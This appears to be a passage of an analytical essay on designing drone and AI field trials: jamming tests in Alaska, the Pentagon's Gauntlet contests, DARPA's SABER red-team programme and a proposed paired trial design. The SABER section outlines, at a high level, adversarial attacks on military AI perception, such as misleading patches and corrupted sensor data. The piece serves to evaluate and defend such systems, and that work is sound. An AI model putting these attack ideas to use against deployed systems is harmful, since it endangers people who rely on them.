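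Engine trouble and failed launches are hard to blame on jamming. The misses by AeroVironment's drone are more plausibly linked to it, because the drone hit its targets with GPS and missed without it. But the drone was supposed to manage without GPS, so the misses may also reflect unfinished navigation software, with GPS making up for the faults until the soldiers blocked it. Flying the same route with the satellite receiver off and no jammer running would have helped to separate the effects of jamming from those of software bugs. Trent Emeneker, who leads the project, said it was too early to tell them apart, and Defense News attributes the failures partly to each without specifying how much.

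A missed target doesn't show that the detector failed either. If a navigation error takes the drone down the wrong valley, the target never comes into view. Another drone in the trial dived at its target and landed about 24 metres away, which suggests a problem with steering or aim rather than recognition. Conversely, Dragoon's hit on the wrong vehicle would count as an error in a test of target recognition. A tester has to decide before the flight whether the drone must hit a particular vehicle or any vehicle of the right type.

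The Archer, a small quadcopter from the start-up Neros, coped better than the other drones. It kept hovering about three metres above the soldiers as they tried to jam it, because its radio changed frequency at each attempt. But a person was flying it, so the demonstration tested the radio link, not target recognition. It is also unclear how the radio would have performed against modern jammers.

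### Why realistic jamming trials are rare

A jammer can disrupt civilian aircraft, radios and mobile phones as well as the drone it is aimed at. In the United States, a test that interferes with GPS or communications needs approval under Pentagon, Federal Aviation Administration and Federal Communications Commission rules. Flying a drone beyond its operator's sight outside a military base also requires a waiver. Many military ranges lack the equipment for such tests, and larger programmes compete for time on the best ranges.

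Emeneker began looking for a site the summer before. His first choice was Ukraine, but getting approval there wasn't feasible. He told Stockman that the Alaskan range was the only place where the organisers could get permission to fly the drones while soldiers tried to jam them.

These limits also affect what a trial can show about a detector. Permission is easiest to get in remote places, which tend to have few buildings, parked cars or other objects that a detector could mistake for the target. The Alaskan site was a sparse dirt range with nearly 21 hours of daylight, so the trial could show little about how well the drones would detect a vehicle in a town at night.

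### Trials since Alaska

The 11th Airborne Division worked with DIU again later in 2025, this time on detecting drones by their radio signals in extreme cold. *11th Airborne Division Conducts Groundbreaking UAS Experimentation in Alaska* (Roth, 2025) reports that the soldiers located the drones' control links and that the cold affected battery life, but it gives no detection or failure rates.

In September 2025, US special forces staged a drone attack on a Florida airfield defended by counter-drone troops. The exercise was modelled on a Ukrainian attack on Russian air bases. The Pentagon is changing its counter-drone strategy as a result, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon replicated a Ukrainian-style drone attack in Florida* (2026).

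The largest successor is the Drone Dominance Program, a series of contests called Gauntlets that DIU helps run. Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) reports 49 companies with 79 types of drone in the second contest's qualifying round. According to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (2026), 19 companies with 23 types then flew 1,858 sorties in the main event in Colorado.

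Officials said that each of the 11 types they evaluated at long distance had reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10. The first figure counts types of drone, and a type may "reach" 15 kilometres if just one of its many flights does, while the 24% appears to be a share of individual drones. The qualifying round had also removed most of the entries. The drones probably improved, but these numbers can't show by how much.

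Officials also did not publish separate results for flights with and without jamming. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* describes "continuous electronic warfare" as part of the plan. If the jamming was continuous, there were no flights without it to compare against.

The second Gauntlet had a more experienced opponent than the Alaska trial. Phantom Defense, a Ukrainian company, built the counter-drone environment. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian producer that neutralized more than 7,000 drones over 100 square kilometers*, credits the company with stopping the 7,000-plus drones within a single year and reports that the organisers invited it to continue.

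### DARPA's SABER programme

The Gauntlets test whole drones, and most of the interference targets their radio links and navigation. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme that focuses on the AI. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Researchers have mostly studied these attacks in controlled conditions, often with full access to the model. The programme is therefore building a red team, which plays the enemy, to attack military systems that could enter service within one to three years.

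Much of the published evidence supports this premise. The camouflaged Peugeot fooled detectors far less often than the simulation had suggested, and most of the traffic sign attacks had no effect on commercial cars. DARPA's 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, describes earlier results as an upper bound on how effective attacks will be. That is reasonable for a single attack that moves from the laboratory to the field, but the bound doesn't apply when an opponent combines attacks, for example by blocking GPS and putting a misleading pattern in front of the camera.

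The plan has two exercises of nine months, each with four experiments. The table summarises them.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous drone with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal cameras, GPS, LiDAR, radar | Cameras, possibly thermal cameras |
| Red team's aim | Lower the average speed to a goal | Lower the mission success rate |

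The red team gets no passwords, pre-installed back doors or model weights (the values a model learned in training) before an attack. It has to gain access itself, for instance by breaking into a database or placing a patch where the vehicle will pass. However, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the experiments will try several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box" (which presumably means that the team can't even query the model). Any report of a result will need to include the team's level of access.

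When a potential bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, DARPA replied that the red team would have to consider effects on several. This makes the test harder and more realistic than most patch studies, because a vehicle whose camera misses a rock may still detect it with LiDAR.

In SABER, an attack counts only if it works through the AI. Attackers may corrupt sensor data so that the vehicle steers wrongly, but they may not take over the steering directly. This rule keeps the programme focused on the AI, although a real enemy would use whichever route was easier. A low success rate for attackers would therefore not show that the vehicle is safe from attack.

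DARPA measures damage by the system's retained performance under attack, $P$, which is 0.4 for a vehicle slowed from 20 km/h to 8. The programme's main score also includes the time $T$ and cost $C$ of the attack, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{red team effectiveness} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}.$$

The weights $\theta$ add up to one, according to slides by the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. DARPA wants the score to rise by 40% between the first and last experiments of each exercise.

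The score can rise without any increase in damage. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. An attack with $P = 0.4$ and $T = C = 0.8$ scores $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$. If the team later does the same damage with $T = C = 0.45$, the score is $1/0.425 \approx 2.35$, an increase of 41%. Anyone who wants to know how well the vehicle's perception withstands attacks therefore needs $P$ by itself, although cheaper and faster attacks also matter to an army.

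Average speed is also an incomplete measure of an attack's effect. An attack that makes the vehicle detect phantom obstacles will slow it down, but one that hides real obstacles might leave its speed unchanged, or even raise it, until the vehicle hits something. Counting collisions and the human supervisor's interventions as well would help.

DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER. It planned to start in November 2025, which would have put the end of the first exercise in November 2026, but the work may be behind schedule. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced one worth $4 million in May. SABER's test design is careful, but there is no evidence yet about whether its premise is right.

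### Covert tests at airport checkpoints

The US Department of Homeland Security has long used a similar design to test airport security. Its testers pose as passengers and try to carry mock weapons or explosives past screeners who don't know they are being tested. In June 2015, ABC News reported that testers working for the department's inspector general had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, or 96%.

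The detailed results are classified, so the figure relies on what officials told the press. If it is correct and the attempts were independent, the true detection rate was probably below about 11%. The inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that November that his auditors, who had no special training, had tested eight airports with consistent results. More skilled testers would presumably have done at least as well.

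The 96% is the failure rate of the whole checkpoint, not of the scanners alone. Roth blamed a mixture of technology, procedures and human error, but the public record doesn't show how much each contributed. A better metal detector would not have prevented one of the failures that ABC News described. The detector raised an alarm, but the screener who then searched the tester by hand missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

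To separate these causes, testers have to record what happened at each stage. Suppose in 100 attempts the scanner raises an alarm 60 times, and the screeners find the item in 30 of those cases. The checkpoint misses 70 items, 40 because the scanner raised no alarm and 30 because the screeners didn't find the item after an alarm. If a better scanner raised 80 alarms and the screeners still missed half of those items, the checkpoint would find only 40. The screeners might miss more than half if the new scanner also raised more false alarms, so testers should count the alarms for ordinary passengers too.

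### How field trials mislead

A trial that lasts a few days rarely has enough runs to estimate a failure rate reliably. It also can't show how many of the failures the opponent caused unless it includes matched runs without interference, which seem to have been missing in Alaska.

Changes between runs make the results even harder to interpret. In Alaska, DIU wanted the companies to fix problems overnight, which is a sensible way to develop a product. Meanwhile, the soldiers were learning to use their jammers. If a drone hits its target as often on the fourth day as on the second, both sides may have improved a great deal, or neither may have improved at all. The last day's results also come from software that engineers had adjusted to that range, those targets and those jammers.

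The Gauntlets give companies a strong financial reason to do the same. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that scores determine the size of orders, and that the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros and 8,000 from Perennial Autonomy after the second Gauntlet. Organisers can reduce the problem by freezing each company's software before the scored runs and keeping one site and one jamming method secret until then, so that they serve as held-out data.

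A friendly opponent may also lack the enemy's equipment and skill. A 2021 report by the US National Academies, cited by Defense News, found that most tests used old threat systems. A drone that fails against 20-year-old jammers will probably fail against modern ones, but success against the old jammers is only weak evidence that it can withstand modern jamming. Hiring a company with recent experience of the war in Ukraine helps, though its methods will also become outdated, and it still needs permission to transmit in the United States.

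Secrecy makes these trials hard for outsiders to check. All participants in SABER's field experiments need a security clearance, and DARPA must approve publications in advance. There is a good reason for this, since an enemy could use a list of what defeats a drone. But when officials release only some figures, they may choose the flattering ones. They could often publish the number of runs, how success was defined and the results of runs without interference, while keeping the attack methods secret.

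### A paired field trial

A paired design provides the missing comparison and yields more information from a small number of flights. In each pair, two drones of the same model, running the same software, fly the same route to the same target, one soon after the other. The opponents choose when, where and how to jam, so they keep most of the freedom that makes a live trial worthwhile. A coin toss then decides which flight they jam. During the other flight, they go through the same motions without transmitting. As far as possible, neither the drone's crew nor the person scoring the flight should know which flight is jammed.

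Here is an invented result for 30 pairs:

| | Hit with jamming | Missed with jamming |
|---|---|---|
| **Hit without jamming** | 8 | 12 |
| **Missed without jamming** | 2 | 8 |

The drone misses 10 of its 30 targets without jamming and 20 of 30 with it. Jamming therefore adds 33 percentage points to the miss rate and accounts for half of the misses in the jammed trials. The other half occur because the drone isn't ready, so the jammed result alone would overstate its weakness to jamming.

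Only the 14 pairs with different outcomes provide evidence about whether jamming matters. If jamming made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time. Both flights in a pair share the same weather and light, so a change in those conditions can't be mistaken for an effect of the jammers. An unpaired trial would also need more flights for the same precision, about 37 or 38 of each kind in this example.

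Very small trials remain weak even with pairing. Each company in the Gauntlet qualifiers brought 20 drones, enough for ten pairs if every flight destroys a drone. For a result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the two flights would need different outcomes in at least six of those pairs, with every difference in the same direction. The main event averaged about 80 sorties per type of drone, which would have been enough for 40 pairs.

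In Alaska, a third flight in each set, with the drone's satellite receiver switched off and no jamming, would have shown whether the drone could navigate without GPS. An independent receiver on the range would have recorded whether the jamming signal arrived. Without that record, a drone that hits its target because the jammer failed looks the same as one that resists jamming.

A trial also benefits from a day or two of unpaired runs in which the opponents can try anything, including methods that don't fit a schedule. If a method works, the tester can treat it as a lead and repeat it in new pairs, with the software still frozen.
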